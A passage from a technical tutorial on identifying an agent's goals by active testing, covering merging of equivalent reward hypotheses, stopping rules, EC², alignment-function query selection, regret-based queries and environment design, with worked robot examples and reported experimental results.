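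This result differs from the plain average after merging, which selected test 1, because the two calculations assume different probabilities. Weighting the three pairs of classes equally amounts to giving each class a probability of one third, while adding up the members' probabilities gives A 60%. If B and C are equally probable, test 2 scores higher whenever the probability of A is above about 55%.

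The investigator therefore has to decide whether A deserves extra probability for having three members. It does not if the members are the same goal in different units, such as dollars, cents and euros. The investigator should then assign a probability to the class before dividing it among the members. In the bridge example, the two equivalent candidates were different goals, one of which was to fall into the water. If each was plausible in its own right, adding their probabilities is correct.

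### Information gain and the stopping rule

Merging also leaves information gain unchanged. Let X be the behaviour in a test and let H(X) be its entropy, which measures how uncertain the investigator is about X before the test. The information that the test is expected to give about the hypothesis h is

H(X) − Σ P(h) H(X | h), summed over all hypotheses,

where H(X | h) is the uncertainty about the behaviour that would remain if the investigator knew that h was true. All members of a class K predict the same distribution of behaviour, so H(X | h) is the same for each of them and can be written H(X | K). Adding up the members' probabilities gives

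H(X) − Σ P(K) H(X | K), summed over all classes.

The first term is also unchanged, because merging doesn't alter the overall probability of any behaviour. A test therefore gives as much information about the hypothesis as about its class, so an investigator who chooses tests by information gain will choose the same ones whether or not duplicates are merged.

Duplicates do affect the decision to stop. The investigator's total uncertainty about the hypothesis has two parts:

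H(h) = H(K) + Σ P(K) H(h | K), summed over all classes.

The first part is uncertainty about which class is correct. The second is uncertainty about which member of the class is correct, averaged over the classes. Members of a class always assign the same probability to the observed behaviour, so Bayes' theorem multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. Each member's probability within its class therefore never changes, so H(h | K) never falls.

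With five equally probable candidates, the total uncertainty is 2.32 bits, of which 1.37 concern the class and 0.95 the member within it. Suppose class A is correct and the investigator tests until this is practically certain. The uncertainty about the class falls to zero, but the uncertainty about the member rises to 1.58 bits, because the investigator is now sure that the true hypothesis is one of A's three equally probable members. None of them can exceed a probability of one third, so a program that waits until one hypothesis reaches 95% will run forever if A is correct, although it will stop normally if B or C is correct.

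The investigator can avoid this by applying the rule to classes. For noiseless tests, the method in *Adaptive Submodular Ranking and Routing* (2016) stops once all hypotheses that fit the results are in one class. Bıyık and colleagues' stopping rule, which compares information gain with cost, works without merging equivalent hypotheses.

Duplicates can also distort the final answer. Suppose A has a total probability of 45%, split equally among its three members, while B has 30% and C has 25%. A program that returns the most probable single hypothesis returns B, even though A is the most probable class.

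### Groups whose members behave differently

These proofs require every member of a class to predict exactly the same behaviour in every test. They may fail if the investigator has grouped candidates that are only similar, or candidates whose differences don't interest the investigator.

Golovin and colleagues study groups of this kind, which arise in their work from errors in test results. Suppose every test has two outcomes, and the investigator knows that exactly one result in a series of N tests will be wrong, but not which one. The investigator can replace each hypothesis with N copies, each of which predicts an error in a different test. Every copy then makes definite predictions. Copies of the same hypothesis predict different results, but they form a group because the investigator only needs to know which hypothesis the true copy came from.

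An ordinary search can waste many tests on differences inside a group. In an example adapted from Golovin and colleagues, a robot pursues one of 100 objects, all equally probable, and the investigator wants to know only whether it is object 100. Each test offers one object and records whether the robot takes it. Offering object 100 answers the question at once. But generalized binary search, a common method, chooses the test expected to rule out the most probability, and by this measure all 100 tests are equally good. It may therefore start at object 1 and work upwards, which takes about 50 tests on average.

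Scoring each test by the information it gives about the group solves this example, because object 100 then scores highest. But Golovin and colleagues construct other cases in which this method needs far more tests than the best plan, because some tests are useful only in combination and the method scores each test on its own.

Their own algorithm, EC², considers only pairs of hypotheses from different groups and weights each pair by the product of its probabilities. A test eliminates a pair if its result rules out at least one of the two hypotheses, and the algorithm chooses the test expected to eliminate the most weight per unit of cost. In the example there are 99 such pairs, one for each object paired with object 100. Offering object 100 eliminates all of them, whatever the robot does. Offering object 1 eliminates only one pair if the robot refuses it, which is by far the more likely result.

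The expected cost of EC² is at most 2 ln(1/p) + 1 times that of the best possible plan, where p is the smallest initial probability of any hypothesis. For 100 equally probable hypotheses, this factor is about 10. The guarantee is loose, but it also applies to groups whose members behave differently, so EC² is worth considering when candidates have been merged using a tolerance.

### What to report

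When only one class of equivalent hypotheses remains, the investigator reports the whole class, along with the class of tests and the behavioural model that define it, because the tests cannot distinguish between its members. For example, an investigator whose tests have distinguished pay from working hours as the agent's goal can report that the agent tries to earn as much as possible, but not that it values cents instead of dollars.

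The report should also describe what the members of the class have in common. In the A/B environment, if the agent is Boltzmann-rational with a known β, every member makes going right better than going left by 0.8. One member rewards the agent for leaving through B and another for arriving there, so the conclusion should include neither description. If the members are different goals, the report should name them. If it says only that a robot "wants to cross the bridge", readers will not know that a robot that wants to fall into the water would fit the tests equally well.

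### Choosing one reward function for a particular use

Sometimes the investigator has to supply a single reward function or prediction, for example to plan for a new environment. If all members of the class give the same answer for that purpose, any of them will do. If not, Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, recommend the answer whose worst possible error is smallest. Let L(r, x) be the loss from giving answer x when r is the true reward function. The investigator chooses x to minimise

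the maximum of L(r, x) over all reward functions r that fit the data.

The first version of *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) illustrates this with a driver who is late and drives at 100 km/h on a road with a 50 km/h limit. One reward function describes someone who always drives fast, and another describes someone who breaks the limit only when late. Observing the driver on other late days can't distinguish them, but for a day when the driver is on time, the first predicts 100 km/h and the second predicts 50. An investigator who picks one of the two could be wrong by 50 km/h, while predicting 75 km/h limits the error to 25.

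If the true reward function is one of the original two, any reward function that predicts 75 km/h is false. It is a compromise for one purpose, and the investigator should not present it as the agent's goal. Another purpose may need a different compromise, so Lazzati and Metelli advise calculating a separate reward function for each use.

The same method applies to choosing an action. Suppose the data fit two reward functions, which give three actions rewards of (1, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0.5). The first action earns 1 less than the best action if the second function is true, and so does the second action if the first function is true. The third action is never the best, but it earns only 0.5 less than the best action under either function.

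Lazzati and Metelli also recommend calculating the worst-case loss of the chosen answer, which shows whether the data are good enough for the purpose. They simulate a person, Alice, who values three kinds of object on a road, and estimate how much she prefers a policy of always steering right to one of always steering left. The true difference in return is 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, the reward functions that still fit give differences from −0.62 to 1.02. The midpoint, 0.20, could be wrong by up to 0.82, whereas an arbitrary choice from the set could be wrong by up to 1.64. The range includes both positive and negative values, so the feedback doesn't establish which policy Alice prefers. The investigator should report the range along with the midpoint.

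An investigator who has probabilities for the members could minimise the average loss instead. But if the members are equivalent, no test has changed their relative probabilities, so the answer depends on the investigator's initial beliefs. If the investigator initially thought there was a 90% chance that the driver speeds only when late, the average prediction is 55 km/h, which is 45 km/h too low if the driver always speeds.

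### Keeping the information needed to split a class

A new test, a new behavioural model or a new place of use may separate candidates that the investigator has merged. To be able to split the class, the investigator should record:

- the full reward function of every member, and its share of the class's probability
- the test class and behavioural model, including the discount factor and any assumption about β
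- the change that connects each member to the representative, such as a scaling factor or a set of potentials
- how the investigator established the equivalence, and with what tolerance
- the complete results of every test.

The connecting change indicates which new tests are worth looking for.

When such a test becomes available, the investigator divides the class's current probability according to the members' recorded shares. Suppose class A has reached 90%, its three members have equal shares, and the new test separates the first member from the other two. The first member then forms a class with a probability of 30%, and the other two form a class with 60%. The investigator doesn't need to repeat or reanalyse the earlier tests, because they couldn't have changed these shares. The max-min criterion now includes the new pair, and the procedure continues from step 5.

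This shortcut is valid only if the members made exactly the same predictions in the earlier tests. If the investigator merged members whose predictions matched only within a tolerance, many small differences in past results may add up to useful evidence, so the investigator needs to recalculate the probabilities from the complete record.

The same applies if the behavioural model changes. An investigator who doesn't know β has to merge dollars and cents. If they later learn from another source that β is 1, the old results can separate the two. An investigator who kept only the class probabilities would have to run the tests again.

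## Choosing tests by what the remaining differences would cause

Merging deals with differences that no test can reveal. An investigator can also waste tests on differences that show in the agent's behaviour but don't affect how the investigator will use the answer.

Suppose a household robot collects one sort of object, and its owner wants to know whether the robot can safely be left alone in the kitchen. The owner has four hypotheses about what it pursues: red mugs (probability 0.3), blue mugs (0.3), red knives (0.2) and blue knives (0.2). In a colour test, the robot chooses between a room of red objects and a room of blue ones. In a kind test, it chooses between a room of mugs and a room of knives. Each hypothesis predicts which room the robot will choose in each test.

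The colour test gives 1 bit of information about the robot's goal and the kind test gives 0.97 bits, so an investigator who maximises information gain runs the colour test. But that leaves the probability that the robot pursues knives at 40%, when the kind test would have shown the owner whether it does.

The investigator needs a score that counts only the differences that matter. Merging candidates would not help here, because the two tests together separate all four. Exact duplicates are not the cause of the problem either, since merging them does not change the order in which information gain ranks tests.

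### Alignment functions

In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) let the investigator define which differences between reward functions matter. A person compares pairs of trajectories and says which is better, and the investigator keeps a probability distribution over the parameters w of the person's reward function R_w. The investigator also supplies an alignment function f(R_w, R_w′), which is larger the more closely the two reward functions agree in the respects that matter for the intended use.

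Ideally, the investigator would ask the questions that best align the learned reward function with the true one. The true one is unknown, so Ellis and colleagues replace it with a second, independent draw from the investigator's current beliefs. This works if those beliefs favour parameters that align well with the true reward function. Ellis and colleagues expect the beliefs to do so as long as the best-aligned parameters also predict the person's answers well.

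Planning a whole series of questions is intractable, so the method chooses one question at a time. It picks the question Q that maximises

Σ P(q | Q) E[f(R_w, R_w′) | q], summed over the possible answers q,

where w and w′ are two draws from the beliefs the investigator would hold after answer q. Calculating this directly would require new samples for every answer to every question. Bayes' theorem avoids the problem. After answer q, the probability of w is its current probability times P(q | Q, w) / P(q | Q). With two draws, P(q | Q) appears twice in the denominator, and one of these cancels the P(q | Q) at the front. The score becomes

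Σ E[P(q | Q, w) P(q | Q, w′) f(R_w, R_w′)] / P(q | Q),

where w and w′ now come from the investigator's current beliefs. One set of samples is therefore enough to score every question in a round.

In the robot example, let f be 0 for two candidates that pursue the same kind of object and −1 when one pursues a mug and the other a knife. Before any test, the expected alignment is −2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = −0.48. It stays at −0.48 after the colour test but rises to 0 after the kind test, so this criterion selects the kind test.

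Information gain is the special case in which f is the logarithm of the probability that the investigator will assign to w after the answer. The average of f is then minus the remaining entropy, so maximising it minimises the uncertainty about w. Because this f doesn't compare two reward functions, maximising it favours certainty about every parameter, even those that don't affect anything the investigator cares about.

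Ellis and colleagues also show that choosing one question at a time achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible improvement if no question can lower the expected score and the expected gain from a question never grows as answers come in. They acknowledge that common scores in reward learning lack the second property, called adaptive submodularity.

Some natural choices of f lack the first property too. Suppose three equally probable candidates predict that the agent goes right with probability 0.50, 0.54 and 0.58 in the intended use. The investigator sets f to 0 for candidates within 0.05 of each other and −1 otherwise. Only candidates 1 and 3 count as different, so the expected alignment is −0.22. A test that shows whether candidate 2 is true would lower the expected alignment to −0.33, so the program would score the test as harmful even though it is informative. Setting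 f to the negative of the gap between the two predictions avoids this, because the same test then reduces the expected gap from 0.036 to 0.027.

### Three experiments with simulated answers

Ellis and colleagues compare information gain with up to three versions of their method, each with its own f:

- The log-likelihood version measures how probable each reward function makes the answers that the other favours, over a set of questions from the intended use.
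- The EPIC version uses minus the EPIC distance.
- The ρ-projection version turns each reward function into Boltzmann probabilities over a fixed set of trajectories and uses minus the distance between the two lists.

In every experiment, the investigator asks questions in one domain and uses the learned reward function in another. A Boltzmann model generates the answers, and about 95% of them choose the trajectory with the higher reward.

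The first experiment uses synthetic trajectories with 15 features each, and the reward is a weighted sum of those features. In the source domain, every feature follows a standard normal distribution. In the target domain, ten of the features are almost exactly −1 or 1, and the other five still follow a standard normal distribution. Over 50 randomly generated reward functions, the log-likelihood and ρ-projection versions both clearly outperformed information gain, and each did best on its own measure.

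In the second experiment, a simulated robot arm feeds a patient and must learn where to hold the spoon. The questions show a Sawyer arm, but the learned reward function is for a Jaco arm. The reward is minus the distance to an unknown goal position. Over 100 runs, all three versions outperformed information gain on all three measures.

The third experiment uses Reddit comments to learn a reward function for writing quality from a forum about veterinary questions and apply it to one about philosophy. The reward is a weighted sum of features such as sentiment, readability and relevance to the original post. Across 50 randomly generated sets of weights, the log-likelihood and ρ-projection versions both outperformed information gain. But the log-likelihood version ended up ahead of the ρ-projection version even on the ρ-projection measure, although it was behind after the first few questions.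 Ellis and colleagues suggest that this may be because questions are chosen one at a time, or because some measures suit some domains better. An investigator therefore can't assume that the best f for choosing questions is the one used to judge the result.

Ellis and colleagues report an improvement of "up to 85%" over earlier methods, which is the best case. The Reddit experiment uses real text, but no person answered questions in any of the three experiments. The new method also has an advantage by design, because its f can use examples from the target domain and information gain does not. The experiments show that using this knowledge helps when the investigator has it.

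### Regret between plausible goals

An investigator can also measure consequences in lost reward. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) proposed maximum-regret queries, which Ellis and colleagues describe as follows. For two candidates a and b, let ξ_a and ξ_b be the best trajectories under each. The method picks the pair with the largest value of

P(a) P(b) [R_a(ξ_a) − R_a(ξ_b) + R_b(ξ_b) − R_b(ξ_a)]

and asks the person to choose between ξ_a and ξ_b. The bracket adds up what each candidate would lose if the investigator acted on the other. It is zero for two candidates with the same best trajectory, but an equivalent pair does not stall the method, because the method takes the maximum over pairs instead of the minimum. The method does require the investigator to find the best trajectory for every candidate.

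The units of the reward functions affect this score. Suppose an agent can earn 100 dollars in ten hours or 80 dollars in five. The bracket is 20 + 5 = 25 when the candidates are "dollars" and "fewest hours", but 2,000 + 5 = 2,005 when they are "cents" and "fewest hours". If the list includes cents, that candidate will dominate the choice of questions. The investigator should put all candidates on a comparable scale before calculating regret.

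*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) combines regret with information gain. Its method keeps a set of policies that could plausibly be optimal, finds the two whose difference in return is most uncertain, and chooses the question expected to give the most information about that difference. In the paper's illustration, a robot collecting food for a person has two plausible routes. Both pass the cherry and neither passes the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn, two questions instead of four.

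Lindner and colleagues measured regret after 20 questions in a simulated corridor where a robot must stop at a goal. For a swimming robot, regret was 2.4 with their method and 13.3 when questions were chosen by information gain about the reward. For a four-legged robot, the figures were 2.2 and 17.2. However, their method took about 40 hours to run, while the alternatives took two or three. On a set of standard movement tasks, their method did better on average but worse than random questions in a few. Lindner and colleagues add that it may not be the best choice for learning a reward function that generalises, because it is designed to find a good policy in one environment.

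### Choosing environments by regret

Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply regret to the choice of environment. A person demonstrates a task in environments that the investigator selects, and the investigator wants a reward function that works in all of them. Write V_R(e, π) for the expected return of policy π in environment e under reward function R, and V*_R(e) for the highest return possible. The Bayesian regret is

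BR(e, π) = Σ P(R) [V*_R(e) − V_R(e, π)], summed over the candidates,

and the investigator chooses e to maximise the minimum of BR(e, π) over all policies π. This is the environment where even the best policy the investigator could choose with current knowledge would fall furthest short on average. The minimum is easy to find because returns are linear in the reward. The policy with the lowest average regret is the optimal policy for the average reward function.

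The two rooms from the green-door example show how this differs from the max-min criterion. Three candidates are equally probable, and each gives a reward of 1 for leaving by its preferred door. In both rooms, two candidates prefer the door on the left and one prefers the door on the right. Going left is the best policy and loses a reward of 1 with probability 1/3, so each room scores 0.33, compared with zero on the max-min criterion. A room where the green door is also the left door and the nearest has a regret of zero, and so does a room with no way out.

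Kleine Buening and colleagues give two algorithms. ED-BIRL is for small environments. In each round it:

1. draws reward functions that fit the demonstrations so far, assuming a Boltzmann-rational person
2. finds the environment with the highest minimum regret for this sample
3. records new demonstrations there.

ED-AIRL is for large or continuous environments, where sampling in this way is too slow. It fits a separate reward function to the demonstrations from each environment and a joint one to all the demonstrations. It then chooses the next environment where the joint estimate does worst according to the separate estimates. The joint estimate has a potential-shaping term for each environment, so only the part of the reward that the environments share counts as the goal. ED-AIRL rescales the separate estimates before comparing losses, which avoids the problem of units. The number of policies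 it must train grows with the square of the number of rounds.

The first test of ED-BIRL used a maze with three goal squares and some lava, where the investigator could add or move obstacles. After three rounds with two demonstrations each, ED-BIRL had located all three goals and most of the lava. Repeated demonstrations in one maze revealed only the nearest goal. Randomly generated mazes did not reveal all the goals either, and some had no solution, which made demonstrations in them useless.

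Kleine Buening and colleagues also tested ED-AIRL on harder tasks, including simulated robots with altered bodies or gravity. Each method learned reward functions from 50 demonstrations, and the researchers then trained new policies on those reward functions in ten environments that the methods had never used. In the table, 0 is a random policy's score, 100 is the expert's, and ± gives the standard error.

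| Task | Chosen environments (ED-AIRL) | Random environments | One environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 ± 2 | 53 ± 12 | 52 ± 7 |
| Hopper | 52 ± 4 | 56 ± 4 | 34 ± 4 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 ± 13 | 40 ± 11 | 16 ± 7 |
| Swimmer | 69 ± 12 | 53 ± 5 | 44 ± 8 |
| Ant | −86 ± 5 | −95 ± 3 | −97 ± 5 |

Using several environments worked better than using one, except in Ant, where all three methods failed. The evidence that choosing them carefully beats choosing them at random is weaker. ED-AIRL did better in the maze and Swimmer, but slightly worse in Hopper and HalfCheetah, where the differences are within the margin of error. In Swimmer, copying the expert's actions scored 130, far above any of these methods. The maze task included an environment where the agent could not move, and ED-AIRL avoided it in all five runs.

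### Two kinds of zero

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that if every environment has a policy with zero average regret across the candidate reward functions, weighted by their probabilities, then the average reward function gives an optimal policy in every environment. Regret is never negative, so an average of zero means zero regret for every candidate with positive probability. The optimal policy for the average reward function is therefore optimal for each of these candidates, including the true reward function if it is among them.

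The investigator can therefore stop testing when the regret is zero in every environment, because the current estimate is good enough for the whole test class. A max-min score of zero for every test doesn't indicate whether the work is finished. With the candidates "dollars", "cents" and "fewest hours", the max-min score is zero from the start, when the investigator doesn't know whether the agent cares about pay or hours. The regret is positive then, because no choice of job suits all three candidates, and it falls to zero once the tests have ruled out "fewest hours".

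The remaining candidates can predict different behaviour even when regret is zero. Suppose one candidate assigns more reward to the left door than the right, and another assigns them equal reward. Going left is optimal under both, so regret is zero, but an agent indifferent between the doors may go right. An investigator who will act on the agent's behalf can ignore this difference, but one who wants to predict the agent should compare predicted behaviour instead of regret.

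### Cutting edges between groups

When the possible uses form a short list of decisions, the investigator can group the candidates by decision and use EC², the algorithm from the previous section. EC² scores a test by the weight of the pairs it eliminates, where each pair joins two candidates from different groups. Golovin and colleagues call each of these pairs an edge, and a test cuts the edge when it eliminates the pair.

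In the kitchen example, the groups are mugs and knives. The four edges each have a weight of 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, for a total of 0.24. If the colour test shows that the robot pursues something red, only the edge between red mugs and red knives remains, so the test cuts 0.18. A blue result also cuts 0.18. The kind test cuts all 0.24 whatever the result. The table compares the scores.

| Score | Colour test | Kind test |
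|---|---|---|
| Expected probability ruled out | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Information about the goal, in bits | 1 | 0.97 |
| Expected alignment after the test | −0.48 | 0 |
| Expected weight of edges cut | 0.18 | 0.24 |

The colour test has some value under EC², even though it leaves the probability of knives at 40%. It has none under Ellis and colleagues' criterion, because that criterion rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one after each answer, while EC² keeps the original weights.

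This credit is useful when tests work only in combination. Suppose the four goals are equally probable, and the owner wants to know whether the robot will take a neighbour's things. The red mugs and blue knives belong to the owner, and the blue mugs and red knives belong to the neighbour. Either test alone leaves the probability that the robot will take the neighbour's things at 50%, but both together settle the question. A score based on information about the group gives each test zero, and an alignment function that compares only ownership shows no improvement from either, so both criteria stall even though no two candidates are equivalent. EC² gives each test a score of 3/16, out of a total of 4/16, and so selects one and then the other.

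The previous section gave the guarantee for EC² as 2 ln(1/p) + 1 times the cost of the best plan, where p is the smallest initial probability. That figure needs correcting because it depends on a general theorem about greedy selection that has since been revised. *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover* (2024) reports that the theorem originally claimed a factor of 1 + ln Q in 2011, where Q measures the size of the problem. An update in 2017 proved only the square of this, and *Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover* (2022) then proved 4(1 + ln Q). For EC² with 100 equally probable hypotheses, the substitution used in the original proof turns these into factors of about 10, 104 and 41, so the investigator can rely on 41. The factor still grows only with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses, whereas for information gain about the group, Golovin and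 colleagues construct cases where it grows almost in proportion to the number of hypotheses.

When test results are noisy, Golovin and colleagues group the possible complete sets of results by the decision each would lead to, aiming to reach the decision the investigator would have made after running every test. They also tested a faster approximation, EffECXtive, on a question about human goals. Each test offered a choice between two lotteries, and the hypotheses were four economic theories of how people weigh risk. In simulations with fixed parameters for each theory, EffECXtive identified the correct theory more often than information gain did. When the parameters were uncertain, information gain did slightly better. They then gave 11 people 30 tests each. Expected value maximisation best fitted seven people, prospect theory best fitted two, and the other two theories best fitted one each.

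### When groups overlap

*Near Optimal Bayesian Active Learning for Decision Making* (Javdani, Chen and colleagues, 2014) gives each decision a region, the set of hypotheses for which it would succeed. A region often contains several hypotheses, and regions may overlap because more than one decision may succeed for the same hypothesis. Testing stops when a single region contains all the remaining hypotheses.

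Overlapping regions resolve the earlier difficulty with tolerances, where candidate 2 was close to candidates 1 and 3, but those two were too far apart to count as the same. Candidate 2 can belong to both {1, 2} and {2, 3}, so the investigator only needs to rule out candidate 1 or candidate 3.

Edges between pairs are not always enough when regions overlap. Suppose the regions are {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}. Every pair fits in some region, so there are no edges to cut, but no decision suits all three candidates. Javdani and colleagues use hyperedges, which connect k hypotheses or groups of hypotheses that do not all fit in one region. Here k is 3, and one hyperedge connects the three candidates. A test that rules out any candidate cuts the hyperedge, and the investigator can then decide. The algorithm, Hyperedge Cutting, chooses the test expected to cut the most weight. When regions don't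 overlap, k is 2 and the method is the same as EC². The published guarantee for Hyperedge Cutting, k ln(1/p) + 1, depends on the same theorem as the guarantee for EC² and needs the same correction.

Javdani and colleagues tried the algorithm on film recommendations, where any film from a suitable category would do. With eight overlapping categories, it needed 6.7 questions on average. A version of EC² with the same stopping rule needed 8, and a method that maximised the immediate value of each answer needed 10.3. In a second task, where a robot arm felt for a button before pressing it, the immediate-value method did just as well, probably because two or three tests were usually enough. Computation time grows quickly with the overlap, from 0.03 seconds at k = 2 to nearly two minutes at k = 5. The algorithm also assumes that test results contain no noise.

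### Merging first or scoring consequences

Which approach is better depends mainly on what the investigator will do with the result.

| Situation | Suitable approach |
|---|---|
| The report must say which goals fit the evidence, or later uses are unknown | Merge, then use max-min or information gain |
| Every pair of distinguishable goals must be well separated | Merge, then use max-min |
| There is one known use and a measure of agreement for it | Alignment function |
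| The investigator will act for the agent in a range of environments | Maximin Bayesian regret |
| There is a short list of decisions, and test results are reliable | EC², or Hyperedge Cutting if decisions overlap |

Scoring consequences takes more work, because the investigator must define the intended use and often find an optimal policy for every candidate in every environment. Merging exact duplicates first reduces that work and shows which candidates differ only in their units.

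An investigator who scores consequences should look at how much disagreement remains as well as the gain expected from each test. If no single test is expected to produce a gain and the remaining regret or misalignment is zero, the work is finished. If some disagreement remains, the tests may be useful only in combination, and the investigator can score pairs of tests or switch to EC². If combinations don't help either, the remaining candidates may be equivalent in the test class but not in the intended use. An alignment function can detect this because it can compare candidates in environments where the investigator cannot run tests.

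A change of purpose is easier to handle with an alignment function than with merged groups, because the investigator keeps a probability for every candidate, including those that currently count as the same. If the owner of the kitchen robot later needs to know which colour it prefers, the investigator can replace f and continue from the existing probabilities.
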